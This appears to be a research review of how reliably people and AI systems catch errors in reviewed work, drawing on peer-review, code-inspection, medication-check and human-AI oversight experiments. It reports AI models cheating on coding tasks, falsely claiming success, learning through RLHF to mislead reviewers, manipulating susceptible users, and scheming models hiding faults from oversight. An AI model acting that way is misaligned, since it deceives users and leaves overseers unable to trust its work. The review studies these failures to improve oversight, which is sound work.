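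Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, using a Claude model that could look up figures one at a time. Lijo put a wrong figure in 12 of 40 briefs, a rate of 30%. When the reviewer was given the true rate, it caught every wrong figure. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and nine of the 12 faulty briefs went out with the wrong figure.

In another version, the instructions also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but this did little to help. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Across all versions of the test, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the errors got through because it did not look up those lines.

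The experiment used a single AI model whose instructions spelled out the costs, and Lijo says it is not direct evidence about people. Human reviewers seldom have such explicit costs, and many would feel obliged to read something they sign. But they have the same incentive, and a reassuring claim about the drafter gives all of them a reason to skip the same items. They can then miss the same errors, even if they would have noticed different ones had they looked.

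A team can justify skipping checks if it measures the error rate first. By Lijo's rule of thumb, the team needs about 67 fully checked drafts in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.5%.

### Selection for approval

In the examples so far, hard errors were a fixed minority, but selecting work for approval can make them the majority. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on making later AI systems safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, but warns that training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges. This amounts to rewarding correct research on tasks that people judge well, but where human judgement is systematically flawed, the remaining errors will resemble those that people miss.

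The example with easy and hard errors gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose three reviewers filter an AI system's output, and developers train a new version on whatever the reviewers approve. If the new version makes easy and hard errors in the proportions that survived review, 92% of its errors are hard, and a reviewer's average detection rate falls from 72.5% to about 11%, even though the reviewers are as good as before. The new version may well make fewer errors in total, but reviewers will catch few of them and may take their lack of findings as a sign that the work is sound.

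AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers have no practice catching. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. An error like this is easy to fix once someone points it out. Other errors may lie in arguments that people cannot follow at all, and adding reviewers would not help with those.

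Bowkis and colleagues argue for this mechanism but do not measure it. As evidence that current models make misleading errors, they cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes present failed work as success, but evaluators caught these cases, so they are not examples of errors that get past review. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. Experiments that train models for human approval test the mechanism more directly.

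### Correlated evidence in safety assessments

Reviewers can approve ten sound papers and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but much weaker if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, because an error in that theory could make all ten wrong.

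As a hypothetical example, suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose the papers all rely on the same theory, and after reading them the assessor still sees a 10% chance that the theory is false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence and the probability goes back to 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A good test of the theory might bring it below 5%, but even a hundred more papers based on that theory would not.

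Shared assumptions are only one source of correlation. The agents that produce the research may share training data and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and the people who review it may share biases. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but comparing papers two at a time can miss a dependence that appears only in a larger group.

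Using fewer papers would make the correlations simpler, but if an agent picks them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, which has used Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a map makes known dependencies explicit, but it can include a shared assumption only if somebody has thought of it.

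### Whether later evidence corrects the error

Reviewers also miss errors in human research, but science has progressed anyway, which Bowkis and colleagues attribute to iteration. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea, so peer reviewers did not have to spot the mistake. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anything reveals the error.

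This argument applies to fewer review loops than it might seem to. If the housing charity sends out the tribunal's old address, a tenant will suffer for it by finding the tribunal gone, but the charity can correct its next letter. Errors in code and test questions often show up in use too. Iteration is also slow in some ordinary sciences, and Bowkis and colleagues say it is less effective in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Some safety assessments are different because the first clear sign of an error could be the disaster that the assessment was meant to rule out.

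Even for safety assessments, developers could reply that they would get feedback if AI capabilities grow in small steps. A flawed assessment of a slightly more capable model would lead to visible misbehaviour in limited use, and developers could fix their methods before the stakes rose. Bowkis and colleagues partly agree. They say misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions.

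Safety-critical software offers some support for this reply, since engineers must judge a plane's software before any crash. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that several safety-critical systems used separately written programs, with no reports of catastrophic failures from software design faults. They thought it reasonable to believe that the separate programs had helped, but could not tell how much.

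However, taking small steps only works if failures become visible while they are still small. Unlike flight software, a scheming model might hide its faults by behaving well for as long as its use was limited, so an uneventful trial would be weak evidence of safety. Other failures may appear only when a model becomes capable enough. Bowkis and colleagues mention gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If a new model gains this ability, every paper that assumed it was impossible becomes unreliable at once.

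Developers can also get feedback without releasing anything. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts tasks that experts can grade, testing agents on completed research without showing them the results, and having one team hide errors in a set of papers for another team to find. All three provide ground truth or something close to it, but only for tasks that people have already solved or graded.

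### Tolerating a fraction of wrong answers

One proposal in alignment research is meant to reach conclusions that hold up despite people's blind spots. It builds on debate, a method in which one AI system defends a statement and another attacks it in front of a human judge. The two systems break their disagreement into smaller and smaller questions until they reach ones that a person can answer directly.

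The proposal assumes that for a question drawn from a probability distribution μ, the human answer is wrong with probability at most a small ε, and that nobody knows which answers are wrong. Bob may mark a set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument for her statement that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

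This handles shared blind spots better than adding reviewers does, because Bob can make related answers fail together. If ε is 1% and questions about a certain statistical method make up 0.5% of μ, Bob can mark all of them. Alice then needs an argument that does not depend on that method, and ten papers that rely on it would help her no more than one.

Bob's set of marked questions would usually be too large to write down. It might work instead to freeze a copy of Bob and ask it about one question at a time, whether it would mark it. Sampling questions from μ then shows whether it marks too many. The frozen copy would need to have planned much of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

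A more basic problem is which questions μ should describe. It could cover the questions that people normally face, or those that trained debaters put to them. Suppose people get one in a thousand normal questions wrong. If the debaters learn to steer every dispute towards those questions, people will always answer wrongly, even though the assumption about normal questions is still true. Selection for approval likewise favours the errors that reviewers miss. Developers could instead define μ by the debaters' questions, which they can sample by running debates, but they would then have to assume that people rarely get these unusual questions wrong.

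The rule might also make Bob too powerful. Only a tiny fraction of all the answers people could give may bear on one narrow statement. If Bob can choose which questions to mark after he sees the statement, he may be able to mark every relevant one, and Alice would lose even when she is right.

Finally, checking ε by experiment requires ground truth, which is missing for many of the questions that matter most. One response is to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and count how often their answers differ from the usual reviewers' answers. This gives some idea of ε but misses errors that the expert teams also make. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This finds the most cautious setting at which the system is still useful, but people's real error rate could be higher.

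## Experiments that plant errors for human reviewers to find

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. On average, the reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of these areas. A few commented on four or five, and many commented on none.

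The trial compared reviewers who knew the authors' names with reviewers who did not, and signed reports with unsigned ones. Neither hiding the names nor signing the reports significantly changed the number of weaknesses that reviewers mentioned, but hiding the names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe a larger test at the medical journal BMJ. Over several months, they sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on academic publishing, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part in reviewing each paper. On average, they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29%, 30% and 33%.

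Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject it. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding each error, three independent reviewers would find 64% of the errors. They find fewer when some errors are harder to find than others, as in the model described above.

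Reviewers also differed in how many errors they reported. On the first paper, the standard deviation of that number was 1.9, but it would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same independent 29% chance of reporting each error. Some reviewers were evidently more skilled or thorough than others, or wrote down more of what they saw.

A letter in Times Higher Education illustrates the last possibility. Its writer had unknowingly reviewed a BMJ test paper, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. Counts of reported errors can therefore understate what reviewers are able to find. Stopping early makes sense when the decision is whether to reject a paper, but in a loop that revises the item, it leaves any unlisted errors for the next round.

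A paper's conclusions can also affect how closely reviewers check it. In another experiment, reviewers read one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript, which differed only in whether the result was positive. They found more errors in the version that reported no effect, and scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although the methods were identical. An appealing result could therefore lead several reviewers to miss the same errors.

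### Training and checklists

The BMJ test was also a randomised trial of training. Schroter, Black and colleagues had reported the trial earlier in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group had no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

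| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Home-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper, but they still missed about six. The gain from training was smaller in the third paper and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for first-paper scores and multiple comparisons. These averages probably overstate how many errors the BMJ's reviewers as a whole would find, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67).

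Reviewers were better at reaching the right verdict than at finding errors. Schroter and colleagues thought papers this poor should be rejected, and 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found less than a quarter of its major errors. Among trained reviewers, 92% of the package group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled the BMJ trial with three others, totaling 616 reviewers. It found no effect of training on the quality of reports. However, results varied considerably between the trials, and all four had a high risk of bias because participants dropped out.

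Telling reviewers exactly what to check may work better than general training. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test with 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module, then used a checklist tool to judge whether one manuscript properly reported nine aspects of its trial. Two experienced assessors provided the reference answers. On average, the junior researchers classified 6.39 of the nine aspects correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review and 4.5 expected from random guessing.

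This comparison favours the checklist, since ordinary reviewers may notice a gap in reporting without mentioning it. The errors were also real omissions rather than planted ones, and a reader could find most of them by looking for a particular statement. A checklist would be less useful for errors that its writers had not anticipated.

### Adding reviewers and sessions

Software inspections, in which colleagues read code to find defects, provide a direct test of adding reviewers. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly varied the arrangements for 88 inspections during the development of a compiler at Lucent Technologies. Each team had one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The reviewers read the code separately, then met to agree on a list of defects. Some code went to two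 teams, with or without repairs in between.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| One reviewer or two | Two found more defects |
| Two reviewers or four | No significant difference |
| One team of two, or two teams of two | No significant difference |
| One team of four, or two teams of two | No significant difference |
| Two teams, with or without repairs in between | No difference while both arrangements were in use |

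The defects were real, and nobody knew how many there were, so the experiment gives no detection rates. Only seven inspections used a single reviewer in a single session, 13 used four reviewers, and nine included repairs between sessions. With groups this small, the results do not rule out a modest gain from a third and fourth reviewer.

Still, the lack of a clear gain is puzzling, because the reviewers mostly found different defects. In the typical inspection, no defect appeared on more than one reviewer's list before the meeting. If each reviewer finds the same number of defects and none overlap, a four-person team should find twice as many as a two-person team.

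Porter and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit was lost in the meeting. Larger teams rejected a higher proportion of the issues that individuals had raised, possibly including some true defects, and teams of four found no more new defects through discussion than teams of two. If true defects were rejected, the third and fourth reviewers may have noticed defects that never reached the author because their colleagues disagreed. A review loop that requires reviewers to agree on each objection would have the same weakness.

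Teams need some way to filter objections. Only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while preparing turned out to be true defects, and the rest included false alarms and matters of style. Across all inspections, teams discarded about 26% of the issues during meetings, but 30% of the defects found were first noted in those meetings.

An attempt to estimate how many defects remained also failed because of the lack of overlap. Polya's formula divides by the number of errors that both reviewers found, which was often zero. Reviewers who find different errors may complement each other, or each may be finding a few of a great many defects. They could also all be missing the same other defects.

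Repairing defects before the next session makes an inspection resemble a full review loop. Inspections that did this with two teams of two took a median of 20 working days, compared with about ten for the other arrangements. Developers complained that this arrangement disrupted their schedules, and the researchers stopped using it after four inspections.

### Checks that start from the first answer

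Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose before giving it to a child. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, she knows the answer and confirms it.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on 298 nurses who were observed giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. When the rules required a double check, nurses nearly always did one, but it was rarely independent. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, than with single checks. Double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

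*Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* also reports that errors were less common and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to. Choosing to check may lead people to look harder, but this was not a randomised trial, and careful nurses may both make fewer errors and ask for more checks. But nurses may also choose to double-check the riskiest doses, which would make the checks look less useful than they are.

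These results are evidence against primed checks, but they show little about how well independent checks would work, because so few of the checks were independent. Other research does not answer this question either. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed the published studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

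A study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, suggests why nurses prefer primed checks. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the wards were short-staffed, and the nurses had little time and often knew the patient and the drug. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

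Even when two people check, they may skip the step that contains the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes practice emergencies in which clinicians made 29 errors that a double check could still have caught before the drug was given. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't notice the error. In the other 15, they apparently didn't check that step. More careful reading might have caught the first 14 errors, but catching the other 15 required a more complete check.

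*Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, did use planted errors. Participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight problems, far better than the journal reviewers. But this total includes hazards that most people avoid in normal practice, such as drawing up the wrong volume, which only 5% did. They noticed four of the errors 58% of the time on average: a documented allergy (55%), an incorrect drug (55%), a mismatched wristband (60%), and an expired drug (63%).

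In the simulation, nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while physicians were more likely to notice the allergy. Pairing a nurse with a physician might therefore catch more errors than pairing two nurses, but only if both check. Participants performed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check.

### When errors are rare

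In laboratory experiments in the 2000s, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They start to expect no target and more readily answer that an image is clear. This matters for tasks such as baggage screening, where almost every bag is harmless, and could matter for reviewers whose AI system is usually right.

Targets are just as rare for a second searcher. Suppose each searcher misses 10% of targets when they are common and 30% when they are rare. If the searchers are independent, a pair would miss 1% of common targets and 9% of rare ones, so rarity would triple the individual miss rate but raise the pair's ninefold. The pair will do worse still if rarity also leads both people to skim the same unremarkable images.

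The journal tests could not show this effect because their papers were full of errors. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of noticing each of nine major errors has a 95% chance of noticing at least one, which may be enough to reject the paper. If the paper has only one of those errors, the chance is 29%, and rarity could lower it further. Journals could therefore reject most papers as bad as the test papers and still accept most papers with a single serious error.

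Records of ordinary reviews may hide a loss of vigilance. In an experiment by Porter and colleagues, the median number of defects found per thousand lines of code fell from 18 in the first phase to 10 later. They suggest that it fell because developers had become better at testing code before inspection, knew the programming language better, and were working from clearer requirements. But the count would also have fallen if reviewers had come to expect fewer defects and searched less carefully.

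Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. The equivalent for document review would be occasional practice batches with many planted errors and immediate feedback on what reviewers missed. However, searching an image in the laboratory takes only seconds, so the benefit may not carry over to reviewing a long report.

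### Planted errors and AI errors

Editors and trainers mostly plant errors that a competent reviewer should catch, whereas training an AI system for approval can select for errors that get past reviewers. The reviewers in these studies also worked in the relevant field. Doctors and researchers reviewed medical papers, developers read colleagues' code, and clinicians checked drugs. Someone reviewing an AI system's answer on an unfamiliar subject could easily do worse.

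Some AI errors should be easier to find, though, because a reviewer can look up an invented reference or run a faulty program, whereas finding a flaw in a trial's design may require judgement. A detection rate of 30% for medical papers is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for AI output in general. The problems with primed checks and team meetings seem more likely to apply to AI review, because they arise from how people divide the work rather than from the source of the error.

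An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing planted errors into normal work. The housing charity could add 50 drafts with known mistakes to its queue over several months, without telling reviewers which they were, and remove them before any were sent. If reviewers caught 25 of the mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 36% to 64%. The charity should also include AI errors that tenants had reported after receiving a letter, and count these separately. Reviewers would probably catch fewer of these than of the invented mistakes, since reviewers had already missed them once.

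## Experiments in which people check the output of AI systems

In one experiment, people spent about 20 minutes researching each answer from an AI system but did no better than if they had accepted every answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. They gave a final estimate after researching the question online without other AI tools.

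GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly. For each question, half of the participants also received six AI-written suggestions about what to look up. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the control group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the spread of scores makes it unlikely that the suggestions raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research in total, but the average score was still slightly below GPT-4's.

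Participants may nonetheless have caught some errors. Someone who overruled three of the 12 wrong answers and three of the 36 right ones would still score 36 out of 48, because the false alarms would cancel out the corrections.

On average, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

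Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose that 75% of answers are right, and that research reveals errors in 30% of the wrong ones without casting doubt on any right ones. An answer in which no error is found is then 81% likely to be right. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%, because it drops to zero for those found to be wrong. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to what they found.

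Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer explained that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

The suggestions may have made it harder to find contrary evidence, because they guided where people looked and came from the same model that had made the errors. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. In the first of two recruitment waves, participants with suggestions did significantly worse than those without, but the second wave showed no difference.

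Recchia and colleagues say their results may not apply to expert reviewers, easier material or stronger methods, such as multi-turn debates between AI systems. Newer models also make fewer errors, which makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on them. When there are two possible answers, overruling the AI helps only if more than half of the reviewer's objections are correct. The reviewer must therefore be more than three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one if the AI is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time.

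### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI system answered difficult questions better than the system alone or people without it. They suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the system. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for some of the improvement.

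On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent none. This would make sense if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest.

Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the AI is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. If she copies the AI whenever she doesn't know, she will get 82% right. If she worked alone and guessed among four options whenever she didn't know, she would get 55%. Together they do better than either would alone, even though nobody has checked the AI's reasoning. If the AI improves until it makes mistakes only on questions she can't answer, the two together will do no better than the AI alone.

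People may have talked longer about harder questions, so the transcripts can't show that cross-examination was useless. Bowman's other test used long stories that participants had no time to read in full, and it showed no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants could rarely know those answers in advance, so the simple strategy would not have worked there.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who answered four hard questions each and could discuss them freely with GPT-3.5. The AI alone got 75% right, while people using it got 69%, which was significantly worse. Other participants, who also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the AI's score.

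These results are consistent with a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which Recchia and colleagues cite. People and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but did better than either alone when people were better at it. Human review may therefore improve accuracy least on tasks where people most need the AI's help.

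However, average accuracy counts every error equally. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten harmless answers and stops one disastrous action would lower the average but could still be worth having. None of these experiments tested that case.

### Attitudes to AI and the effort of correcting it

Reviewers can differ widely in how many AI errors they notice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Bias in the Loop* that people's existing attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of error detection, and that who did the reviewing mattered more than how well the AI performed. If an organisation staffs its review team with volunteers who all like the technology, they could therefore all miss the same errors. Choosing only sceptics might not solve the problem, since people who expect errors may also raise more false alarms.

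Beck and colleagues also found that people accept more mistakes when correcting them takes more effort. A reviewer may suspect an error and still approve the item to avoid rewriting it, whereas reviewers in Lijo's model skip a check because they expect to find nothing. If the housing charity required reviewers to redraft every letter they rejected, its log might show fewer errors simply because reporting them had become more work. The charity could instead let reviewers flag a problem quickly and ask someone else to write the correction.

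### Training a model for human approval

The experiments so far used models whose training did not involve the reviewers. Reviewers are likely to do worse once a model has been rewarded in training for convincing people like them, because that training selects for output that wins their approval.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, compared how well people checked a model's answers before and after RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. It made the model better at convincing reviewers but no better at the tasks. After the training, reviewers accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems, although nobody had trained the model to deceive people. The reviewers had only three to ten minutes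 for each item, so the experiment does not show how they would do with hours or with tools that could test the answers.

Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. If deployed models did the same, a developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see few signs of the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how easily a model could identify real people who are open to manipulation.

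Other research tries to train models to produce answers that are easier to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in which a "prover" model learns to give reasoning that a weaker "verifier" can assess accurately. The method also trains a "sneaky" prover to write wrong but convincing solutions, which gives the verifier practice in catching them. Unlike a simple reward for approval, this method requires known correct answers during training, so it is easiest to use in subjects such as mathematics, where developers can establish those answers without asking the reviewer.

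### Human gates in an AI research pipeline

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In the supervised version, a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. Fixed code also handled the data and statistics. In the unsupervised version, the AI wrote its own code and moved from stage to stage without approval.

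The supervised and unsupervised versions both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each completed 100 runs across four datasets. The failure rate was 72% without supervision and 16% with it. Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 unsupervised runs but only three supervised ones.

However, the two failure rates measure different things, because only the supervised version could refuse to publish a study. A run failed if the research that the pipeline approved or passed on had a critical defect, so a run in which the person refused to publish a flawed study counted as a success. Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying that the system is meant to keep unreliable claims from going forward, which is a sensible goal for a safety gate.

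Other figures in the paper show how much this rule matters. Three experts judged whether each study was feasible, whether its causal method was credible, and whether its claims matched its results. In the supervised version, 35 of the 100 runs failed on causal method, but 16 counted as failures overall. At least 19 runs had a defect that the headline figure leaves out. Refusals to publish are the likely reason, though the paper does not report how many there were.

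If every run with a defect counted as a failure, the supervised failure rate would be at least 35%. It could be higher because 17 runs failed on feasibility and 22 on consistency, and some of these may have passed on causal method. Supervision would then have roughly halved the failure rate at best, rather than cutting it by more than three quarters. At least 19 of the 56 percentage points of improvement, or about a third, depend on the rule for what counts as a failure.

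A gate that refused every study would have no failures under this rule. If exactly 19 supervised runs ended in refusal, 81 studies went forward, and 16 of them, or 20%, were defective. The comparison would be fairer if it also included how many sound studies each version published and how many sound studies the gates blocked. The experts were not told which version had produced each run, but a record that ended in a refusal could only have come from the supervised version.

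Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies to separate the effect of the human gates from that of the fixed code. The failure counts were:

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| AI-written code | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Overall, 13 of 40 runs failed with human gates and 21 of 40 without them, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. The evidence for fixed code is stronger, since 11 of 40 runs failed with it and 23 of 40 without it. The scoring rule also favours the human gates, so this experiment can't show that they reduced the number of defective studies.

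One case suggests how the two safeguards can work together. The AI proposed to measure whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, using city residents for comparison. This design works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme. A statistical test in the fixed code showed that their trends differed before the scheme began. AI reviewers initially understated this problem, but after further rounds of review the person refused to publish. The person did not have to find the flaw unaided, because the code had already exposed it.

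The study didn't measure how long the gatekeepers spent on each decision or whether other people would have made the same choices. It therefore offers little guidance on how closely someone must read to get these results, or whether they could keep reading that closely through hundreds of studies.

### Rejecting an error or explaining it

Refusing to publish ends the matter, but many loops send rejected work back to the AI for revision. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested how much the AI needs to be told. They presented 300 patient cases to AI systems in stages, revealing only the information available at each point. When a system made its first serious error, they continued the case in four ways:

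- The system received no feedback.
- A bare rejection told it that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider.
- A structured correction gave the problem, the right action and the reason.
- A prose correction gave the same content as ordinary text.

People with clinical backgrounds then judged the results for 150 of these errors, without knowing which feedback each continuation had received. Senior physicians settled major disagreements.

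| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The prose version resolved 72.6% of errors, about as many as the structured one. The bare rejection was hardly better than no feedback, so an approval button that lets people reject an output but not explain why may do little to improve the next attempt. Four of the seven systems were fairly small open models, and only those four were tested on two of the three sets of cases. Stronger models might make better use of a rejection.

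Together with the findings of Beck and colleagues, this creates a problem for designers because the AI needs detailed corrections, but reviewers who have to provide them may object less often. Having one person flag errors and another explain them could help, as long as the second person can tell what the first one thought was wrong.

#### New errors after a correction

A new potentially unsafe problem also followed 30.2% of structured corrections, 10.5 percentage points more than after bare rejections (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1 points). Only 39.6% of cases ended with the original error resolved, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem within two stages.

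Chen and colleagues suggest that the AI can keep following a correction after new test results have made it outdated. In support of this, claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after corrections and 13% after bare rejections. This accounts for only part of the increase. A reviewer who checks only whether the AI fixed the original error will miss the new one.

Reviewers who look only at the final answer can also miss harmful decisions. Among hospital cases in which an AI system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. A reviewer who approved only the diagnosis at discharge could not have prevented these failures.

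An AI model found the errors and wrote the corrections in this experiment, so the results do not show how well clinicians would supervise these systems. The raters judged that 72% of the corrections were clinically valid and that 9% introduced a new risk. In practice, someone must notice an error before correcting it. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical notes, so clinicians stopped at most 42% of them. If reviewers noticed 42% of the errors in the experiment and wrote equally good corrections, and the others were resolved at the rate seen without feedback, about 45% of the errors would be resolved, rather than 73.6%.

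#### Disagreement about what counts as an error

Clinicians often disagreed about whether there was anything to correct. In a pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 decisions, all of which an AI judge had flagged as errors. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows for more than two raters:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

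Here P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and Pe is the share expected to agree by chance, given how often the raters use each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa was 0.28 for whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 for whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and only 0.04 for whether it was unacceptable. If, for example, 60% of the ratings were "error" and 40% were "no error", two ratings would agree 52% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean they actually agreed about 65% of the time.

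These agreement figures would probably have been higher if the sample had included plainly good decisions, which are easier to agree on. Still, review loops often send people the cases that an automated check has flagged, and for such cases in this study, the verdict would have depended heavily on who reviewed them.

In the main experiment, the combined judgement of the raters and senior physicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. In the other 66, the AI may have received an unnecessary correction. These doubtful corrections do not explain the new problems, because among the 84 confirmed errors, new unsafe problems were still 11 percentage points more common after a structured correction than after a bare rejection, almost the same gap as in the full set.

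### Whether AI critics see what people miss

Since people miss many AI errors, developers have tried using other AI systems to point them out. An early example was CriticGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2024 and trained to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and on naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they seem to have contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms.

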